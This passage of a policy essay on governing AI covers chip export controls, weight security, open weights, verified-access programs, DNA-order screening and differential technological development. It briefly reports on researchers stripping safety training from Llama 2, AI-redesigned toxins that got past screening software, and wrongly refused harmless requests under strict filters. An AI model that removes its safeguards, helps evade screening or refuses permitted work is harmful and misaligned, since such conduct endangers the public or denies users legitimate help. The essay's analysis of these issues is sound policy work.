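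This case supports Dickinson's warning about vague laws but also shows a weakness in his remedy. He wants judges to adapt the law case by case, and here they took 35 years to settle what a central phrase meant. Courts also usually act after someone has been hurt and need an identifiable defendant who can pay, so they can deal well with a chatbot that defames someone but poorly with a pandemic.

Dickinson accepts that specific rules go out of date. Writing federal regulations has become so burdensome that agencies often avoid updating them, a problem lawyers call ossification. He therefore prefers broad standards to precise rules. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed can cover a new kind of vehicle without amendment, while a fixed speed limit may not suit it. But drivers lose the certainty of a posted number. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on a purpose shows that a broad standard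 can also work in a law aimed at a particular danger.

### Rules that came before the harm

Governments have sometimes acted before anyone was hurt. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put them there. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely in war. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed cloning human babies, and nobody is known to have cloned one.

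As with biologists' early restraint on mirror-image bacteria, the danger these rules addressed was easy to describe, and few people stood to lose much from a ban. Armies had other weapons, and no industry depended on human cloning. AI is much harder to restrict because it is already useful to more than a billion people and the companies that sell it earn large sums. The early bans are therefore good evidence that law can come first, but they are also a reason to expect it to come late when the technology is valuable.

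### When it pays to wait

Waiting can also be a deliberate and sensible policy. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the finance concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that is unsure about a new factory may gain by waiting until it knows more about demand. Rinehart argues that a regulator that acts now likewise gives up a valuable chance to write a better rule later. He adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI.

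How far this argument goes depends on what might happen during the wait. Suppose a permanent rule would cost society 10, and there is a 20% chance that the danger it prevents is real. (The figures are invented.) After a year, everyone will know. If the danger is real, the year without a rule does harm *L*, and society then pays 10 for the rule anyway. Regulating now costs 10, and the expected cost of waiting is:

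0.2 × (*L* + 10)

Waiting costs less than the rule when *L* is below 40. For a chatbot that gives bad advice about refunds, *L* might be 1, and waiting would cost only 2.2. For a pandemic, *L* might be 10,000, and waiting would cost about 2,000. Even if the chance of a pandemic were 1%, waiting would cost about 100, ten times as much as the rule.

Economists have used the same reasoning to argue for caution. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knew how much it was worth. Preserving it keeps both choices open, because developers can still build on it later, but nobody can restore it once they have built. The option argument therefore favors whichever choice is easier to reverse. That may well mean waiting rather than passing a badly drafted rule on chatbots. It also means holding back a model that might help someone make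 a pandemic virus, since nobody can recall the model or the virus after release.

A rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it can keep more options open than a permanent one. Suppose the rule above costs 3 in its first year and 7 over the rest of its life, and that it lapses if the danger turns out to be false. Regulating now would then have an expected cost of only 4.4:

3 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.4

Waiting would be better only if *L* were less than 12. This assumes the rule lapses, which Dickinson would doubt because agencies and large companies often come to benefit from rules meant to be temporary.

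Rinehart answers the worry about existential risk by saying that "detection is more important than prevention". Detection is enough only if the warning comes early enough for the government to respond before the damage is done, and asymmetric acceleration would leave less time to respond. Detection also depends on someone collecting the information. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its own model has reasons to keep quiet, and most countries in the World Internet Conference's survey still lacked stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. Waiting for problems to appear makes more sense where laws such as SB 53 already require companies to report what goes wrong.

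## Restricting dangerous uses of AI while keeping the benefits

Someone who wants to do serious harm with AI needs chips, a trained model's weights (its parameters), and answers that the developer may not want the model to give. Some attacks also need physical supplies, such as DNA. Governments and companies can restrict access to each of these. Controls on chips act earliest, but they affect many people who have nothing to do with weapons. Controls on DNA orders affect far fewer people but act later, when the attacker may already have the instructions.

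### Chips and computing power

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, so a government that controls the chips may be able to keep a rival state or an unlicensed company from training one. Chip controls do much less to restrict the use of existing models, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Both are hard to make, and more of either gives a more powerful result. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes in an appendix that a chip is more like a centrifuge, because it processes the raw material, which is data. Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in some ways and harder in others.

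| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled dual-use item | A single company at some steps of production | Chips |
| Stockpiling | Enriched uranium keeps indefinitely | Chips fall behind within a few years | Chips |
| Detection | Radiation can give it away | Chips look like other electronics | Nuclear material |
| Use from abroad | A bomb maker needs the material itself | Customers can rent chips over the internet | Nuclear material |
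| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | Better algorithms keep lowering it | Nuclear material |
| Finished product | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the file can copy a model | Nuclear material |
| Peaceful uses | Few | Very many | Nuclear material |

The small number of suppliers is the best argument for chip controls. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that as of 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make the most advanced processors, and TSMC dominated. The controls can also be narrow enough to leave phones, cars and ordinary computers unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

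Smuggling is a serious weakness of chip export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, roughly a third of the country's total. Epoch AI combined one estimate based on indictments and news reports with another based on the number and size of Chinese dealers. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

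Nuclear inspectors try to detect the loss of enough uranium for a single bomb, so losses on the scale of chip smuggling would be a disaster for them. Chip controls can still do some good when some chips are smuggled, because a frontier lab needs so many. By Epoch AI's figures, the smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies that China had only about 9% in all. Smuggled servers can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. The controls therefore seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, though nobody knows how much China would have had without them.

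Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal. In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided that selling computing capacity over the internet did not count as an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the exemption. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is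 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, so a Brazilian university may face a delay that an American cloud company in Brazil does not.

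It is too early to measure the rule's effect. In November 2026 The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign rentals. But the threshold applies to one data center or a linked group, so a company might stay below it by renting from several unconnected ones.

Enforcement can also be slow. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in November 2026, more than a year after investigators began looking into it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that four departments had wanted to do this for months. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented chips to Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia could not find about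 50,000 of them in a 2025 audit, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### How efficiency weakens the chokepoint

Even perfect enforcement would lose its effect over time. A bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1945, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Over two years that gives:

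(1/2)<sup>24/8</sup> = 1/8

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At Ho's rate, a developer could match a model at that threshold two years later with about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and avoid the presumption. Chips are also getting cheaper, and the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen even faster than this.

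Ansari describes other ways around a threshold. A developer can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The developer can also split a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small job. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though these models are far from the frontier.

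Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a global "pause button" for large training runs, accept that any fixed computing threshold goes out of date. They suggest having an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computation. But a lower threshold covers more universities and small businesses, so the controls would eventually stop being narrow, which is what made them attractive.

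Engineers could build meters or off switches into the chips themselves. Ansari cites an estimate that these features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. By then, China may be making its own competitive chips. Countries that import chips may also refuse ones that a foreign government can turn off.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that chip controls may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it. Delay seems to be the most these controls can achieve, and it helps only if people use the time to prepare.

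### Guarding the weights

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because a stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium, while anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights.

Securing a model's weights burdens few outsiders, since the developer pays for it and its staff bear the inconvenience. But the security has to work every time, and a 2024 study by the research organization RAND identified 38 ways to attack it. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

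In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration created an export control category for certain AI model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but would still let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology,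 reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft may keep commercially valuable models from leaving the country, but it would do little to prevent misuse by individuals. A foreign criminal could still use a Chinese model online or download one that its developer had already published.

### The dispute over open weights

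Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. The main argument against this is that nobody can recall the copies or repair a safeguard that fails in them. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without noticeably harming its general abilities. A company can release a closed model's weights later, so those who worry about catastrophe think it should wait when unsure.

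Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy has dangers too. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments, while a company can change or withdraw a closed model during a study. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies, which could otherwise raise prices or decide which opinions customers can use their models to argue for.

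Poorer countries have particular reason to want open weights. A hospital in Malawi could adapt an open model to Chichewa and run it on its own computers, without sending patients' records abroad or depending on a foreign company that might cut off service. Chip controls make this harder, because the largest models need hardware that such a hospital is unlikely to have. Ansari cites researchers who worry that countries without AI data centers (the "Compute Desert") have little say in how AI develops.

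In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but today's are far more capable. Whether to restrict a particular release depends on what it would add. If an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another would deprive its users of a lot while barely hindering an attacker. The case for restriction would be stronger for the first open model that gives substantial help in making a pandemic virus, because later scrutiny could not reverse its release.

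Developers can also choose release options between fully open and fully closed. For robotics, Righetti and Boulanin recommend options such as gradual release, which allows time to watch for misuse, and access for trusted researchers only. Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2025 with text about biological threats. Their filtered models knew much less about the subject and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, with no apparent loss of other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering works better against novices than against experts who already have the relevant papers.

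### Verified users and wrongly refused requests

A developer that doesn't release its model's weights can allow some people uses that it denies to others. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for computer security. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people who verify their identity can do security work that the company restricts for others. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program for professionals who look for software flaws or test their clients' defenses. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and offered Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, only to selected organizations, including large software companies.

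OpenAI announced in 2025 that vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences could use a less restricted version of GPT-5. Such programs permit an activity for some purposes and forbid it for others, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion does.

Verified-access programs exist because a stricter filter stops more malicious requests but also refuses more harmless ones. In an invented example, a company receives a million requests about dangerous pathogens, of which 100 are malicious. A lenient filter stops 70% of the malicious requests and refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones, while a strict filter stops 95% and refuses 5%. A third option lets people who have verified their identity skip the strict filter. These people send 80% of the harmless requests and two of the malicious ones.

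| Filter | Malicious requests allowed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 5,000 |
| Strict | 5 | 50,000 |
| Strict, except for verified users | 7 | 10,000 |

Changing from the lenient filter to the strict one stops 25 more malicious requests and refuses 45,000 more harmless ones:

45,000 ÷ 25 = 1,800 harmless refusals for each malicious request stopped

The strict filter is worthwhile only if allowing one malicious request does more than 1,800 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. If a wrong refusal wastes $1 of someone's time, a request that leads to a $500 fraud does not meet this test. A request with a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic easily meets it, because its expected cost is $10 million. Companies therefore have good reason to be much stricter with requests about viruses than with requests about emails.

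Verification avoids 40,000 of the wrong refusals and lets through about two more malicious requests. The harm from those two depends on who sends them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before any trial. Someone in his position would probably have passed any check of identity and employment. Attackers can also steal a verified user's account.

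The burden falls mostly on honest people who lack the required documents, such as students, independent researchers, and scientists in countries where the company finds it hard to check identities. There are no public figures on how many attacks these programs have prevented. The programs will become less effective as open-weight models catch up, because people can run a downloaded model without verifying their identity.

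### Checking DNA orders

An attacker with a virus's genetic sequence still has to turn it into a virus, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialized companies instead of making it themselves. Many of these companies check the buyer and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If an order matches part of a dangerous virus, an employee asks the buyer what the DNA is for and can refuse the order. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which began in 2009 and accounts for roughly 80% of the world market, have agreed to screen orders this way.

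Screening orders burdens far fewer people than chip controls or filters on general chatbots, because most orders don't match anything dangerous. It also works whether the attacker got help from a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

The evidence on how well screening works is mixed. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The researchers had disguised the fragments with simple tricks, such as splitting the sequence among orders and attaching harmless DNA. Companies that don't share order information cannot easily tell when someone is buying the pieces of one virus from several of them.

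AI can create another loophole by redesigning a toxin so that it may still work but its sequence looks unfamiliar. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in 2025 that many such designs got past the screening software. They warned the software's makers before publishing and helped them improve it. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

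Rules have been slow to catch up with these findings. American screening guidance from 2010 was voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump's May 2025 order on pathogen research called for officials to replace that rule within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. Even a universal rule for sellers would miss laboratories that make short pieces of DNA on their own machines, unless manufacturers built screening into the machines.

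DNA screening also has no equivalent for much computer crime, because a hacker who already has a computer and an internet connection may need nothing else that a supplier could withhold.

### Limiting who has AI, or limiting the damage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose making restrictions the main defense. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that policies limiting how many people can build or obtain powerful AI, which they call "nonproliferation," are very hard to enforce because knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Lasting enforcement would require more international cooperation, and perhaps more surveillance, than governments have achieved for other technologies.

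Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, could make the world less safe. If only a few companies may build powerful models, they gain power over everyone else, and a flaw in one model affects a large part of society at once. A policy that depends on keeping AI from bad actors also fails badly once one of them gets it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology.

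One approach is to put most defenses outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, because the harm depends on where the email goes and what it links to. Email filters and web browsers can check those things. DNA screening also fits this approach, since the seller sees what the buyer is trying to make.

The record of chip controls partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, given the scale of the smuggling and the slow action against Megaspeed. But the controls seem to have raised prices and limited supply despite imperfect enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would give people time to adapt. If dangerous abilities reach attackers within a year or two of appearing in frontier models, society may not become resilient in time.

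The case against restricting AI is strongest for fraud and ordinary hacking, where attacks are frequent, each one does limited damage, and defenders learn from their losses. A two-year delay would achieve little against phishing emails, for example, because criminals can already write them without AI. The case is weakest for a pandemic virus, because a society may not get to learn from a first attack that kills millions of people. A restriction that delays such an attack by two years could give vaccine makers and hospitals time to prepare.

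## Speeding up defenses, institutions and moral thinking

A two-year delay saves lives only if people use the time to build vaccines, air filters or safer software. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, a general strategy he called differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a profitable technology that needs no rare materials or large factories, but he thought people could influence which technologies came first. In biology, that meant advancing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. This would shorten the "period of vulnerability", when a danger exists but an adequate defense does not.

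The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that nothing forced people to develop long sea voyages before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas.

### Protection first

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and other funders, who usually judge each technology separately. It recommends looking for technologies that make others safer. Some, such as the coded locks that the United States began adding to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, modify the dangerous technology itself. Others limit the damage, as seat belts do, or replace the dangerous technology, as solar power can replace coal.

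Solar power is good evidence that people can speed up a chosen technology. Governments and companies supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. Sandberg reports that the price of a panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. After ten doublings that gives:

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11, or about a ninth of the original price

Sandberg also argues that it is easier to start a good project than to prevent a bad one, because either takes only one willing funder. Suppose 20 funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of approving it by mistake. (The figures are invented.) The chance that at least one does so is 64%:

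1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

If the project is protective and each funder has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one approves it is still 99.9%. This favors speeding up defenses over relying on restraint, although one small grant may not be enough to finish the work.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a political argument. In late 2023, he published a 10,000-word essay responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin (2025) calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants technologies such as air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software, which protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that democracy does best where defense is easy, because people who are easy to attack may accept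 a strong ruler who promises to protect them.

The startup incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a program for companies working on such defenses, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that defenses could take decades to build and superintelligent AI might arrive within about six years, so governments must also slow dangerous technology. He replied that he would start with legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week.

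This emergency brake fits poorly with decentralization, since any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The permit would at least cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not use it to favor one country.

### Repairing software before an attack

Software flaws show how much can depend on timing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI helps defenders and attackers find a flaw equally quickly, but defenders get the AI model 100 days earlier. The software's maker needs 20 days to write a fix, and every 30 days after that, half of the users who still lack the fix install it. Attackers need 10 days to turn a flaw into an attack.

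If the defenders find the flaw on day 0, the attackers find it on day 100 and strike on day 110. Users have then had 90 days to install the repair, long enough for the unprotected share to halve three times:

(1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 12.5% of users still exposed

Without the head start, the attackers would strike on day 10, before the repair existed, and every user would be exposed. If both sides had a model that searched twice as fast, neither result would change.

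But attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the repaired software with the old version. They would then learn of it on day 20, when the repair came out, and strike on day 30, when about 79% of users would still be exposed. If automatic updates halved the unprotected share every 5 days instead of every 30, only 25% would be. In this case, faster installation would protect far more people than a longer head start.

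In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in English hospitals. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw and built a tool to exploit it, and a group of hackers then obtained and published the tool. Buterin's liability rule would give organizations a reason to install fixes sooner, because they might have to pay for harm an AI caused using their computers.

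Sandberg's clearest example of a defense that came before the threat is post-quantum cryptography. Its designers were preparing for quantum computers, but it was also ready when AI companies found weaknesses in older codes in 2026.

### Who decides what is protective

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, sympathizes with the strategy but doubts that people can reliably identify protective technologies. One of his examples is President Reagan's proposed missile shield, which sounds purely defensive. By reducing the United States' fear of retaliation, the shield might have tempted it to strike first, and that could have led the Soviet Union to act rashly. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, who could vaccinate one population and infect another.

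Deciding which technologies are protective is difficult. In 2002, Bostrom considered surveillance and superintelligence especially worth promoting because they could reduce many other risks. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, but he thinks it at least plausible that protecting the world will require superintelligent AI.

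People disagree about which technologies are defensive, and someone has to settle this before spending money on them. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. He recommends that independent people with different backgrounds evaluate technologies repeatedly. Sandberg adds that the judgment is easier when a technology acts directly on a harm, and harder when it has many uses. Speeding up defenses is therefore a much better strategy for air filters than for general AI models, because an advance that makes a model better at finding security flaws for defenders usually helps attackers too.

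Nielsen also worries about who will pay for defenses, since markets reward safety mainly when customers themselves are in obvious danger. After several crashes ruined the reputation of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, rival manufacturers learned to build much safer planes. Defenses that mostly protect people other than the customers will need money from governments or charities.

He also notices that the strategy assumes the solution to problems caused by technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it. He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar.

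Differential development narrows the gap under all three readings (motives, understanding and institutions) by reducing how much restraint a technology requires, without making anyone kinder or wiser. But it also depends on moral progress, the slower side of the gap, because people need understanding to choose the right defenses and need institutions to pay for them.

### AI forecasters

AI might also speed up the slow side directly. Better forecasts would help with the shortage of understanding that worried Hans Jonas.

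AI has improved quickly at forecasting. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026 and finished first and second in September, the first win for an AI. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

In a separate Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August, professional forecasters and bots virtually tied. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the 2026 comparison, four of the ten professionals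 individually outscored every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also compares AI with superforecasters and puts the two roughly level. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so the practical benefit of AI forecasting could be large.

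Most of these questions are about whether something will happen, such as whether a party will win an election. Governments more often need to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still have to test. They are hard to score because only one policy takes effect. If a country requires screening of DNA orders, nobody can observe how many attacks it would have suffered without the rule.

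There are also few past catastrophes to learn from. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some of the most consequential areas. AI forecasters may have similar biases. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an Economist article, raises the possibility that prediction has limits neither people nor AI can overcome.

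### Help with collective decisions

An accurate forecast is of little use if people cannot agree on how to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments and companies to build AI tools for advice, negotiation and checking claims now, so that people have tested them before technological change becomes too fast. They also want to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.

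One proposal is to use AI diplomats. Suppose two governments would each accept a limit of 500 missiles, but neither will admit it because the other might then demand further concessions. Each could tell its secret to an AI diplomat. The diplomats would negotiate, report any agreement and forget everything else. This would work only if both governments could verify that the diplomats were fair and had forgotten the secrets. AI could also enforce a treaty, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the treaty might then persist after both sides had come to regret it.

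They think some decisions have to be made before superintelligence arrives, including how to share the power it brings. Rivals who do not yet know which of them will win have a reason to agree to share that power, but the eventual winner may no longer have one.

Researchers have tested more modest tools for discussion. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticized the leading draft, and the AI revised it.

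People preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups tended to move closer to agreement. The human mediators were other participants, so the result does not show that AI would beat a professional.

In an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023), 1,574 people chatted online about gun control with someone who disagreed with them. An AI tool suggested more respectful ways for some of them to phrase their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, but the suggestions did not measurably change anyone's views on gun control.

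These experiments are encouraging for disagreements that come from misunderstanding, but the participants had no binding decision to make. Many institutional delays involve people who understand one another and want different things. For example, the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules largely to spare companies the cost of compliance, which a better summary of everyone's views would not have reduced. Officials would also need time to think, so asymmetric acceleration would remain a problem.

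### AI as a moral adviser

AI could also help people work out what is right, without the drugs or genetic changes that biomedical moral enhancement would require. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor". Users would tell it which values mattered to them, and it would gather the relevant facts and identify the choice that best fitted those values. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers suggested in 2020 that an AI should question users instead, as Socrates did, because people who only receive answers may not get better at reasoning.

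In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on everyday dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times' ethics column. But these ratings don't show whether the advice was right.

Good ratings could even be a problem if people trust bad advice. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued for different answers on different occasions. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of the answers. People's judgments moved toward the answer they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it.

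That study supports two of the main worries about AI moral advisers. People may come to depend on these advisers without noticing, and so get less practice at moral reasoning. Companies could use persuasive models to manipulate their users. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people might protect themselves by distrusting every new argument, including good ones.

AI could also lock in today's values. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that religions and governments have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy their founding texts unchanged. AI could similarly preserve a regime's values, and supply officials and soldiers whose loyalty never weakens. A well-meaning AI adviser could also lock in values. In 1924 many educated people, including Bertrand Russell, approved of sterilizing people they considered unfit to be parents. An AI trained on the respectable books of that year might have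 recommended this to millions of users and made it harder for critics to change those users' minds.

Moral advice therefore mainly addresses poor understanding. It may help people who already want to know what is right, but it would do less for people who do not care, such as someone planning a massacre, because they are unlikely to ask for it.

### Teaching models ethical reasons

An AI adviser must also behave reliably in situations its developers did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) tested whether learning ethical reasons helps. After older Claude models were trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why)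 also helped.

Training a model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score but did not improve its results in separate audits. The model had apparently learned to handle that kind of case without becoming better behaved in general.

Jack Lindsey (December 2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found one method that carried over to new situations and another that did not. But the successful method worked in a few tests on older models, which is a weak basis for trusting a model to advise a government in a crisis.

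### Keeping people responsible

Pope Leo XIV would keep moral responsibility with humans even if the training worked. On 30 October 2026, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

This position allows a judge or a general to take advice from AI, as long as a person makes the decision and answers for it. It is mainly an institutional remedy, because laws have to specify who that person is. That person also has to assess the advice before approving it. A judge who approves every AI recommendation is legally responsible but may have stopped judging and, based on how Krügel's participants behaved, might not notice.

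MacAskill and Moorhouse are more open to rights for AI. They think nobody yet knows whether AI systems could be conscious, and they want institutions to start working on the question early. Companies that own AI systems will have a financial reason to deny that the systems' interests matter, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to the treatment of factory-farmed chickens. Protecting AI from mistreatment would not have to weaken human responsibility, since the law already protects animals from cruelty without holding them responsible for what they do.
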